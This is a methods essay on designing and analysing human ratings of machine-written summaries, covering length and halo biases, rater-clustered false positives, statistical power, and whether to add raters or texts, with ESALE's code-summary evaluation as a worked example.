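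| Run B again with a higher limit | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Dropping only the cut-off summaries turns a false lead for A into a false lead for B, because B is no longer scored on the hardest sources. Dropping those sources for both systems is fair, but it hides how the systems handle long code. Running the system again is best, and it takes little extra work if the researchers do it before they hire raters. If users would face the same limit, the first row applies.

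### Do raters reward longer summaries?

A longer summary has room for more content, so raters who care about informativeness may prefer it even when it uses its space badly. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that length was a significant confounder of summary quality, and that they published results that controlled for it.

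Suppose a panel adds 0.1 points for every ten extra words, regardless of their content. If system A's summaries average 40 words and system B's average 20, A gains 0.2 points. A statistical model with a term for length can estimate that gain and subtract it. But A's extra words may carry useful content, in which case the subtraction would also remove part of a real advantage.

The book study instead asked raters to judge how well each summary used its own length, so they treated a 100-token summary as having a budget of 100 tokens. With this instruction, length had an insignificant effect on judged quality. The instruction may have worked, or the upper limits on length may have kept the summaries similar enough for length not to matter. Those limits ranged from 128 to 384 tokens, depending on how much of the book a summary covered. In the rare cases when a summary exceeded its limit, raters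 saw the truncated version.

Experts may be less swayed by length. In SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues measured how the length of systems' summaries correlated with experts' scores. Kendall's tau was −0.03 for coherence, 0.16 for relevance, 0.26 for fluency and 0.43 for consistency with the article. The correlation with consistency may not reflect a bias toward length, since systems that copy whole sentences tend to write more and make fewer factual mistakes. All four figures are imprecise because there were so few systems.

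The length researchers choose can also change which system wins. The restaurant study measured how useful each summary was by having a model make predictions from it. Beyond about 100 tokens, sentences picked at random did better than all but one of the other simple methods. A system that is good at choosing the single most useful sentence loses its advantage when every summary is long enough to include most of the important information.

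Instructions that affect length can also change scores. *A Prompt Learning Framework for Source Code Summarization* (2023) tested two prompts on ChatGPT. One asked for the purpose of the code in simple English, and the other for a short comment in one sentence. ChatGPT's BLEU score was 3.39 with the first and 9.57 with the second. The prompts differ in more than length, and BLEU is not a human rating. Still, a panel that compares summaries with one-line developer comments would probably also give a paragraph a lower similarity score than a single sentence.

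### Polish and the halo effect

The *halo effect* is the tendency for a rater's impression of one quality of a text to influence their judgement of its other qualities. A rater who finds a summary smooth may assume it is accurate, and one who notices an error may lower all of its scores.

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect among their crowd workers, whose scores showed much the same pattern on all four criteria. One summary was factually correct but included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera":

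| Criterion | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Consistency with the article | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Relevance | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The experts marked the summary down on the right criterion. The crowd workers' four scores were within 0.4 points of one another, and they gave the summary only 3.2 for consistency although it had no factual mistakes. This is one example, though, and crowd workers who hardly read the summaries would also give similar scores on every criterion.

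Crowd workers don't always confuse readability with content. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, the rival system with the worst readability score, 2.85 out of 5, scored 3.23 for informativeness, while another scored 3.47 for readability and 3.18 for informativeness. Hsu and colleagues also included a human-written summary of a different article among the six summaries for each article, and rejected any evaluation that gave it 3 or more for informativeness. A rater who rewards good writing regardless of content is likely to fail this check. But it catches only extreme cases, because a summary of the wrong article is much easier to spot than a fluent summary that omits an important point.

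The largest recent comparison of polish and content, by Liu and colleagues, used 1,820 sources, including novels, research papers, news, recorded talks and EU laws. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of the five AI models on informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than those of two models on coherence. In overall rankings, raters placed the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

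Three features of the study make it unlikely that the result comes from something other than content:

- The human summaries were shorter than the models' relative to the source, so a taste for length would have favoured the models.
- Crowd workers wrote 120 new summaries that no model could have seen in training, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.
- In smaller tests with other prompts and settings, human summaries still won 64% to 75% of comparisons on informativeness and faithfulness, but at most half on coherence.

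Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies found AI summaries as good as human ones partly because they asked for a single overall preference, which lets raters reward fluency instead of content. Their own data support this only in part, because their raters also ranked the summaries overall and still preferred the human ones. Those raters may have paid more attention to content because they also scored the same texts for informativeness and faithfulness. A study could test this explanation directly by asking some raters to score criteria and others to give only a preference.

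Their raters may also share a bias. The researchers admitted only candidates whose scores tracked an expert's, and later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the other raters'. Neither step would remove a bias shared by the expert and most of the raters.

### Expectations and order

What people are told about a system beforehand can affect how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six AI models on three tasks. Each person first read a page describing either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of what people produced depended on which model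 they used, not on the description.

The participants rated a chat model they had used, not a set of summaries, so the effect on text scores could be larger or smaller. But volunteers who knew which summaries came from the researchers' new system would also have a reason to expect more from them. Hiding the system names, as Fang and colleagues did for ESALE, prevents this.

A summary's style can hint at who wrote it even when names are hidden. Liu and colleagues did not tell their raters how many systems there were, or that a person had written one of the six summaries. But the five AI models wrote in a similar way, with less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human writers. The human summary may therefore have stood out, and raters who guessed its origin could have favoured it or marked it down.

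The order of the texts can also affect scores, because a summary may look better after a bad one than after a good one. Suppose the first of three summaries always gains 0.3 points. A system that always comes first then has a false lead of 0.3. If the researchers shuffle the order for each of 50 sources, the false lead between two systems averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.035 points. Shuffling separately for each of five raters, as Liu and colleagues did for their raters, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.015.

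Without shuffling, the effect of order can't be separated from the effects of whatever else changes with it. Morabito and colleagues gave everyone the three tasks in the same order, and the description changed people's behaviour most in the last one. That task was also the most open-ended, so we can't tell from the data whether its position or its content caused the larger change.

### When raters can see a reference summary

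ESALE's volunteers scored each summary's similarity to the developer's comment, and they may also have judged informativeness and relevance against that comment. If so, a summary that adds a true and useful detail the developer left out could lose points on all three criteria for that one difference.

This matters more because references are not always good. In SummEval, the experts gave the published reference summaries 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while a method that copied each article's first three sentences got 4.16 and 4.14. Some references were bullet points joined together, and others included advertising. One ended by telling readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance and the crowd workers gave it 4.4.

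Neither the ESALE study nor SummEval compared scores given with and without the reference in view, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing the reference to only half of the raters. They could also have raters score naturalness, informativeness and relevance first, with only the code in view, and then show them the developer's comment before they score similarity.

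## How often do a few raters produce a difference that is not real?

Two equally good systems will rarely get exactly the same average score. Researchers therefore run a significance test, which estimates the probability of finding a gap at least as large as the one they found if the systems were equally good. This probability is the *p-value*, and by convention a gap is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant difference between systems that are equally good. A suitable test gives a false positive in 5% of comparisons between such systems, but when a few people each score many texts, the usual tests can give false positives in 40% of them.

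### Why 250 scores are not 250 observations

In the ESALE study, each volunteer scored all three systems' summaries of the same code, so every score for ESALE has a matching score for UniXcoder. Fang and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on these pairs for each criterion and language. The test ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether those favouring one system are larger or more numerous than chance would produce. ESALE's lead over UniXcoder was significant in six of the eight comparisons, and the two exceptions were both for naturalness.

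The Wilcoxon test is valid only if the differences are independent. The paired t-test and ANOVA, a test for comparing several averages, have similar requirements. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* shows that the Wilcoxon test gives too many false positives when the differences correlate. The paper's data come from repeated tests of prediction models, but the same problem arises with raters. In each ESALE comparison, ten volunteers each produced 25 of the 250 differences, and a volunteer who likes ESALE's phrasing will tend to favour it in all 25.

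Suppose, as an extreme case, that the two systems are equally good and each volunteer's preference alone decides the winner of all 25 of their pairs. If seven of the ten volunteers happen to prefer ESALE, it wins 175 of the 250 pairs. If the 250 pairs were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. But the results depend on only ten independent preferences, and at least seven of ten volunteers would favor the same system about a third of the time.

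Real scores also contain chance error, which does average out over many snippets. If p is the standard deviation of raters' preferences between two systems, e is the chance error in one difference, m is the number of raters and n is the number of pairs, then:

true variance of the average lead = p²/m + e²/n

variance that the usual test calculates ≈ (p² + e²)/n

The usual test divides the preferences by the number of pairs instead of the number of raters. The table shows the consequences for two equally good systems and ten raters, each with their own snippets, using illustrative values of 0.3 points for p and 0.8 for e.

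| Snippets per rater | Standard error the usual test calculates | True standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 59% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 78% |

More snippets make the false positives more frequent, because the calculated error keeps shrinking while the true error levels off at 0.3/√10, or 0.095.

### A simulation with equal systems

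Steen and Markert measured the problem with simulations based on real ratings. Of the 95 summarization studies in their survey, 34 used a t-test or ANOVA and 47 reported no test at all. Steen and Markert then ran their own study, in which 60 crowd workers scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, and ran another for repetition. The summaries came from four systems and the published references. To describe how the scores arose, they fitted an *ordered logit model*:

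logit(P(Y ≤ c)) = μ_c − (Xβ + Z_a u_a + Z_d u_d)

The left side is the log-odds that a summary's score Y is at most c. On the right, μ_c is the threshold for score c, Xβ is the effect of the system, Z_a u_a is the effect of the rater, and Z_d u_d is the effect of the document. X, Z_a and Z_d only indicate which system, rater and document apply to a given score.

If the threshold for a score of 4 and the system's effect are both 0.5, an average rater has a 50% chance of giving a summary of an average document 4 or less. For a rater whose preference for this system adds 1 to its effect, the log-odds fall to −1 and the chance to 27%.

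The rater and document effects are *random effects*, which follow bell curves centred on zero, as rater severity does in the mixed-effects models described earlier. Each rater has a general harshness (a *random intercept*) and a leaning towards or away from each system (a *random slope*). These leanings average to zero across the population of raters but may not in a small panel. Documents vary in the same two ways, since some are harder to summarize and some suit one system better.

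Steen and Markert then set all the system effects to zero, so that the systems were equally good, and simulated scores for 100 documents with three ratings per summary. They varied the total number of raters from 3 to 300 and ran 2,000 trials for each design. They analysed the scores with a t-test and with a randomization test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

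With three raters in total, about 40% of the tests were significant at the 5% level even though there was no real difference. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each rater judged a single document and the researchers averaged the ratings for each document.

The 40% depends on how much these crowd workers' preferences varied, so a panel with more similar tastes would produce fewer false positives. The three raters do prefer one system's summaries, and the error is in generalizing from them to other readers. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, warns that averaging over participants and testing only across the items they judged risks conclusions that hold only for those participants. Such conclusions would be enough for a company that wanted to know which system its own three editors prefer, but papers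 about summarization almost always make a broader claim.

### How much of ESALE's lead could be preference?

With only ten raters, a lead must be at least 2.26 standard errors to be significant, which is 0.21 points when the standard error is 0.095. ESALE's leads over UniXcoder are smaller than that, at 0.16 on the Java data and 0.08 on the Python data (or 0.11 with the corrected average). Its leads over SiT, 0.44 and 0.51, are large enough.

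The 0.3 is an illustration, because the published results don't show how much the volunteers' preferences varied. If chance error were negligible, the Java lead would be significant with a spread in preferences below about 0.22. Agreement across criteria and languages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same ten people gave all the scores.

Data from other tasks suggest that 0.3 is not extreme. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, fitted similar models to several large sets of ratings of generated text. They chose two typical settings for how much raters vary in their leaning towards a system, 0.04 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.16 and 0.44 on ESALE's scale. These figures are for one system, and differences between two systems would usually vary more. But many of the raters in those datasets were crowd workers, and experienced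 programmers may agree more about code summaries.

### The same problem in a real study

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own data. They asked eight AI models to express the emotion of each sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 scores. In a paired test across sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When they treated each rater as one observation, none of the 28 differences was significant.

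An ANOVA on the same data divides the variation between systems by a measure of the variation expected if the systems were equal. A ratio well above 1 suggests a real difference.

| What the variation between systems (11.85) is divided by | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover variation in single scores (0.64) | 18.62 | below 0.0000000000000001 |
| Variation in how raters lean between systems (20.25) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

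The second divisor is the right one for a claim about raters in general. The raters disagreed about the systems by more than the systems' average scores differed. Removing one rater changed which system ranked first in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

The raters disagreed partly because they weighed emojis differently. One rater's score rose by 0.33 points with each extra emoji, another's by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. The models averaged between 2.6 and 5 emojis per sentence, so the first rater's preference for emojis could by itself create a gap of nearly 0.8 points between two models in that rater's scores.

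The eight models may differ in quality even though no difference between them was significant. With three raters, a lead must be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant, and few real differences would reach that. Choosing emoji is also more a matter of taste than judging a summary's accuracy, so other studies may be less affected.

### Tests that allow for raters

Mixed-effects models account for raters' preferences between systems only if they include random slopes, because a random intercept for each rater removes only severity. *ScholarEval* (2025) used a mixed-effects model because each expert had rated several research ideas, and some experts may consistently score higher than others. As the paper describes it, the model gives each expert one constant shift, so it does not account for any preference an expert has for one of the two systems.

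Statisticians disagree about how many random effects to include. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated experiments in which 50 people responded to 20 items under two conditions. Models without random slopes can give too many false positives, but the fullest model made real effects harder to detect. They recommend keeping only the random effects that the data support. This is risky with five raters, because their scores may be too few to detect raters' preferences for particular systems, even when those preferences are large enough to matter. Keeping the rater-by-system term is safer.

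Even a correctly specified model can give too many false positives when there are few raters. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment and then analyse individual patients. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* judged 64 of 99 such trials to be at risk of too many false positives. In 50 of them, researchers had analysed individual patients from fewer than 40 groups without reporting a suitable correction. Nearly all panels have fewer than 40 raters, so they need a small-sample correction too.

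A simpler remedy is to average the scores until the remaining values are independent. Steen and Markert divided their 100 documents into 20 blocks of five, each scored by its own three raters, so averaging within blocks leaves 20 independent values for an ordinary test. Researchers have to plan the blocks in advance, because the averages may not be independent if crowd workers can score as many texts as they like.

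Five volunteers read one group of snippets and five read the other, so ESALE's evaluation has only two independent blocks. That is too few for a useful test. Fang and colleagues could instead calculate each volunteer's average lead for ESALE and test those ten numbers, but the result would generalise only to other volunteers reading the same snippets. Suppose the ten leads were 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Their average is 0.16, the same as ESALE's lead on the Java data, and seven of the ten volunteers favour ESALE. A t-test on these invented numbers gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant.

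Researchers who prefer the Wilcoxon test can use a version for grouped data. *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* applies such a version to a trial of a treatment for toenail infections, in which 294 patients had up to eight affected nails each. In a text evaluation, raters would replace patients and texts would replace toenails, but ten raters are far fewer than 294 patients.

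### Resampling raters as well as texts

Another approach is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws a new set of texts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead. After thousands of draws, the spread of the leads shows how uncertain the original lead is. The computer should redraw the raters too, because redrawing only the texts leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters.

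Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found through simulation that even five to ten ratings per text are often too few. To keep the analysis simple, they ignored who had given each rating. The same four researchers later corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They used datasets that identify each rater and simulated comparisons between a model that matched the human labels and one with some of its answers changed at random. They ran the comparisons with and without tracking raters across texts. These are some of the results with 30% of the answers changed:

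| Comparison | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels, accuracy, p-value with 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| Safety labels, average error, p-value with 1,000 ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Toxicity labels, accuracy, ratings needed for significance | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity labels, average error, ratings needed for significance | 500 | 1,000 |

Keeping track of which person gave each rating raised the p-values and the number of ratings needed. The size of the increase may be different for summaries, for two reasons. The study's labels concern safety, toxicity and offensiveness, on which people differ for personal and cultural reasons. The study also compared models' labels with human labels instead of asking people to score two systems' texts. But the reason for the increase applies wherever one person rates many texts.

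Resampling can't make up for a tiny panel. With three raters, one bootstrap sample in nine consists of the same person three times, and the bootstrap underestimates how much the average preference would vary between panels.

### Missing a difference that is real

The opposite error is to miss a real difference. A study's *power* is the probability of a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Tests that account for raters' preferences produce fewer false positives, but with a small panel they often have little power.

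Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons between a new system and its best competitor from papers at a 2019 conference. Most of the experiments used 100 texts or fewer, and three ratings per text was the most common design. They simulated studies with realistic variation between raters and texts. In their high-variance setting, which was typical of most of their datasets, three raters and 100 texts gave too little power to detect differences smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on ESALE's scale. In the low-variance setting, studies still usually missed differences of 0.05, or 0.2 points on ESALE's scale, unless each text had ten or more ratings. ESALE's leads over UniXcoder are smaller than 0.2 points.

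A rough calculation gives the size of panel needed. For 80% power at the 5% level, if each rater reads enough texts to make chance error negligible:

raters needed ≈ 7.85 × (spread of preferences / true lead)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a spread of 0.3, detecting a lead of 0.16 takes 28 raters, or about 30 after allowing for the small sample. Detecting a lead of 0.08 takes about 110.

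Card and colleagues point out that low power also makes significant results less trustworthy, because they tend to exaggerate the real difference and sometimes reverse its direction. Suppose ESALE's true lead were 0.1 and the standard error 0.095. About one study in six would find a significant lead, and those studies would report, on average, a lead about twice the real size. If only those studies were published, readers would overestimate ESALE's lead.

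*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2021 study by Howcroft and Rieser, which found that treating ratings on a scale as evenly spaced numbers reduces power further. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends ordinal models like the one Steen and Markert used, which do not assume equal steps between scores.

Asking raters which of two texts they prefer does not remove the need for many judgements. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for 90% power at the 5% level, where δ is how far the share of wins for the better system exceeds one half:

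judgements needed ≈ 2.63 / δ²

If raters prefer one system's text 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 judgements to detect this reliably. With 250, it could reliably detect only a preference of about 60% or more. These figures assume independent judgements, and Lee notes that any dependence between them makes detection harder. If the 250 judgements came from ten people making 25 choices each, the preference would therefore have to be even stronger.

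Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) explain in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that standard power formulas rarely cover studies that sample both people and texts. Researchers can instead simulate their planned study many times, as Card and colleagues did, using estimates of rater variation from a pilot study or published data. If the planned panel is too small, they can recruit more raters or report that the study could not settle the question. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result is not evidence that two systems are equally good.

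## Is it better to add raters or to add texts?

If researchers can pay for 300 ratings of each system's summaries, they could have 300 summaries scored once each or 100 summaries scored by three people each. To find out which system is better on average, they should choose 300 summaries and share them among as many raters as they can afford to train. Scoring each text several times is worth the money when the scores of single texts matter, for example when a model will be tested against the human scores.

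### Crossed and nested designs

In a *crossed* design, several raters score the same texts, while in a *nested* design, only one rater scores each text. In either design, a rater can score every system's text for each source they receive, so that their severity cancels out when comparing systems.

Many studies divide raters into groups, with each group scoring its own shared set of texts. In the ESALE study, five volunteers all scored the same 50 snippets and the other five all scored another 50. If each of the ten had scored a different set of 50, the panel would have covered 500 snippets instead of 100 with the same number of scores.

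Studies in this field usually use crossed designs, in which the same few raters score every text. Only 26 of the 95 summarization studies in Steen and Markert's survey fully described who scored what, and almost all of those used this design. The practice seems to come from other kinds of work. Steen and Markert link it to advice on building language datasets, where each label has to be right. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual three to five labels per item to machine learning research that was not about evaluation.

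### How sources, raters and ratings limit precision

The previous section's formula for the variance of a system's average lead had a term for raters' preferences and one for chance error. A full version also needs a term for the sources, because one system may be much better than its rival on long code and no better on short code:

variance of the lead = source variance / number of sources + preference variance / number of raters + chance variance / number of ratings per system

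Source variance is how much one system's true lead over the other varies from source to source. A source's general difficulty and a rater's severity cancel out because each rater scores both systems' summaries of the same source. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain to psychologists which kinds of variation affect the comparison in each design.

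Suppose the source variance is 0.25 and the chance variance is 0.64. If the number of raters is the same in every plan, the preference term is the same too, and only the other two terms matter:

| Plan for 300 ratings per system | Source term | Chance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sources, 1 rating each | 0.0008 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 |
| 150 sources, 2 ratings each | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 0.0038 |
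| 100 sources, 3 ratings each | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.0046 |
| 60 sources, 5 ratings each | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 |
| 30 sources, 10 ratings each | 0.0083 | 0.0021 | 0.0105 |

The chance term depends only on the total number of ratings, so an extra rating reduces it equally whether the text is new or already rated. A new text also reduces the source term. One rating per text therefore gives the smallest variance whatever the two values are, as long as a new text costs no more than a repeated rating. If suitable sources are scarce, as with specialist medical reviews, extra ratings of the same texts still help. With only 100 sources, the sum of the two terms is 0.0089 with one rating per text and 0.0046 with three.

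### One rating per text does not mean one rater

The number of people usually matters more than how they divide the texts. The next table adds the preference term, using the 0.3-point spread of preferences from the previous section, and gives the standard error of the lead:

| Raters in total | 300 sources, 1 rating each | 100 sources, 3 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
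| 60 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

With three raters, the choice between the plans hardly matters, because both results mostly reflect three people's tastes. Giving all 300 texts to one person to save money would be a serious mistake, because the standard error would be 0.305, far higher than when three people each score the same 100 texts.

In theory, it is best to give each rater a single source, but every new rater must be recruited and trained. Suppose training takes 20 minutes per rater, scoring the summaries of one source takes two minutes, and all the scoring takes ten hours. Ten raters would need a little over three hours of training in total, 60 would need 20, and 300 would need 100. Going from 10 raters to 60 cuts the standard error by more than a third, but going from 60 to 300 cuts it by only about 15% more.

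With the same illustrative values, ESALE's lead on the Java data has a standard error of 0.129. If the ten volunteers had each read 25 Java snippets of their own, it would have been 0.112. If Fang and colleagues had kept the 50 snippets but spread the same number of scores over 20 volunteers, it would have been 0.110, and with both changes, 0.090.

A nested design also simplifies the statistics. Because each rater reads different sources, the raters' average leads are independent, and a t-test on them supports a claim about other sources as well as other raters.

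### Experiments that favour one rating per text

Steen and Markert tested this on ratings they had collected for news summaries, with three crowd workers scoring each summary. They drew many smaller studies from the data, some nested and some crossed, and checked how well each one's system scores matched those of the full study. For the same number of ratings, the nested studies matched at least as well as the crossed ones, and usually better. They also simulated studies with 3 to 60 raters, and the nested ones were always more likely to detect a real difference. The advantage was largest with few ratings.

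In the same data, raters agreed little on coherence (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22), but system scores were stable. When Steen and Markert split the ratings into two halves with no raters or articles in common, the two sets of system scores had an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation was this high partly because the best and worst of the five systems were 1.7 points apart on a seven-point scale. Closer systems would be harder to rank consistently.

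Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion with professional translators. They simulated studies with one translator per document, and studies with two translators per document but half as many documents. The studies with one translator per document gave more stable rankings, by the measure described earlier, for both English to German and English to Chinese. That measure can favor designs that detect few differences, but this probably put single ratings at a disadvantage, because they covered twice as many documents and should have produced more significant differences.

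Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per document, so their data cannot show the effect of ten. They also say that the answer depends on whether raters or documents cause more of the noise. Under the formula above, one rating per document is better in either case if the same people do equal shares of the work. But the formula is about averages, and ratings may also serve other purposes.

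### How few texts are enough?

Researchers rarely justify the number of texts they use. Mei and colleagues found sample sizes from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. None of the 284 papers they reviewed used a power analysis to choose the number. In Steen and Markert's survey, 51 of the 95 studies used fewer than 35 documents.

One Spanish study appears to support such small samples. In *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024) argue that resampling methods can give significant results even when each rater scores few texts. González Corbelle describes the experiment in *Improving Robustness and Reproducibility in Validation of Natural Language Generation Systems*. Three raters used a five-point scale to score 246 texts that a neural system had written from data. The researchers added five artificial raters, including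 one who scored mostly high, one mostly low and one at random, and then drew smaller samples of each rater's scores. For all eight raters, 24 texts gave a distribution of scores equivalent to that of all 246 in at least 90% of draws.

This result applies to one rater's scores for one system. Twenty-four texts may show whether a rater finds a system's output mostly good or mostly poor, but comparing two similar systems takes many more. With the values above, one system's lead over another on 24 sources with one rating each has a standard error of 0.19, even without the preference term. That is larger than ESALE's lead of 0.16 over UniXcoder on the Java data. With 246 sources, the standard error would be 0.06.

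### Experiments that favour many ratings per text

Other researchers recommend far more ratings per text than most studies collect. Homan and colleagues found that even five to ten are often too few. They simulated a pool of people rating each text, for example for how toxic a comment is, and two models meant to reproduce those ratings. Model A behaves exactly like the people, and model B is slightly off. They then measured how many human ratings it takes to show that A is better.

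One of their measures is *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's rating of a text and the average human rating, whether the model was too high or too low. With 1,000 texts, it took at least 25 raters per text to show that A was better on this measure. That is 25,000 ratings, which few studies collect. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting more ratings per text on fewer texts worked better.

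The result was different for "wins", the texts on which A had a smaller error than B. Adding texts helped more than adding ratings. If A's error on a text is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, a new set of raters might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still win that text. A few more ratings would make the errors more precise without changing the count.

*Forest vs Tree* extends this work to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The researchers simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per text, based on five sets of real labels. One measure was accuracy, the share of texts on which a model's most common label matches the people's. Another was *total variation*, which compares the whole spread of labels, so a model does badly if it always answers "toxic" where only 60% of people would. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant difference and the number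 of ratings per text that gave the clearest result with that budget:

| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per text | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
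| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per text were best in four of the five cases. The exception had 12 possible answers, and with so many, a single rating is probably a poor guide to the most common one. For total variation, the best number of ratings per text was always 40 or more. The researchers recommend more than ten ratings per text and consider a budget of about 1,000 ratings enough. Korn and Welty (2026) give the same advice for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, suggesting more texts to match the majority's view and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

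There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, the simulations need very few texts because model B mixes the same share of random noise into its answers to every text. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per text, the panel sees only eight comments, too few to show that a real system does well on some sources and badly on others. Second, the budget of about 1,000 applies when 30% of B's answer is noise, which is a large difference, and when no rater's habits carry over from one text to the next. Pandita and colleagues dropped the assumption about habits in their later study of rater tracking. For the chatbot conversations, the best number of ratings per text for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100. With 20% noise, no budget up to 50,000 ratings was enough to show a difference in accuracy.

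### Why the two recommendations do not conflict

The experiments tested different things. Steen and Markert ranked systems by their average quality, as did Riley and colleagues. If one rater scores one of a system's summaries too high and another rater scores a different one too low, the errors cancel in the system's average, even though each summary has only one score.

When researchers use human ratings as an answer key, the errors do not cancel in this way. Suppose people's average rating of a comment is really 2.0, model A predicts 2.0 and model B predicts 2.3. The true difference between their errors is 0.3. But the researchers do not know the 2.0 and have to estimate it from a few people, whose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the estimate comes out at 2.6, model A looks wrong by 0.6 and model B by only 0.3. Absolute error counts every miss as positive, so an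 estimate that is too high for one comment does not make up for one that is too low for another. Averaged over many comments, the models look more alike than they are:

| Ratings per comment | Apparent error of A | Apparent error of B | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Adding comments makes the estimate of the apparent difference more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.3. If B is wrong by the same amount on every comment, a budget of 2,500 ratings gives a difference of about ten standard errors with 25 ratings for each of 100 comments, and about eight with one rating for each of 2,500 comments.

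The spread of opinion is even harder to measure with few ratings. If 55% of people find a comment toxic, the share of raters who find it toxic has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. A panel of five cannot reliably distinguish a comment that divides people from one that most find toxic.

A study like ESALE's, which asks whose summaries are better on average, needs more texts and more people, not more scores per text. Homan and colleagues say their method could be adapted to ratings of generated text by dropping the answer key and comparing the ratings of each model's outputs. They did not test that version, so their finding about five to ten ratings does not apply directly to such studies.

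Repeated ratings are useful when a summarization study also uses the human scores to test an automatic measure or an AI rater text by text, because a dataset with one score per summary can rank the systems well and still be a poor standard for judging individual summaries. Such tests have become more common. Mei and colleagues estimate that the share of papers using people and AI raters on the same criteria rose from 4% at one 2023 conference to 30% at the same conference in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

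### A shared subset for checking agreement

If only one rater scores each text, researchers can't calculate agreement between raters. They might not notice that two raters understand "relevance" differently, or that one rater's scores bear little relation to anyone else's. A careless rater is also a bigger problem in this nested design, because dropping that person's scores leaves their texts with none.

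In Mei and colleagues' survey, only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed.

A small overlap between raters is enough for the check. Suppose a study collects 300 ratings for each of three systems. Two raters score the summaries of 60 sources, and one rater scores the summaries of another 180 sources. Across the three systems, 180 summaries then have two scores each, close to the median of 190 texts that Mei and colleagues found in papers reporting agreement. The source and chance terms add up to 0.0033, compared with 0.0030 if every summary is rated once and 0.0046 if every summary is rated three times.

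The pairs should rotate, so that each rater shares some texts with several others. If the same two people always overlap, the check can't show whether they differ from the rest of the panel. In Riley and colleagues' English-to-German data, for example, seven translators worked in groups of three on seven sets of documents, with one member changing from each set to the next.

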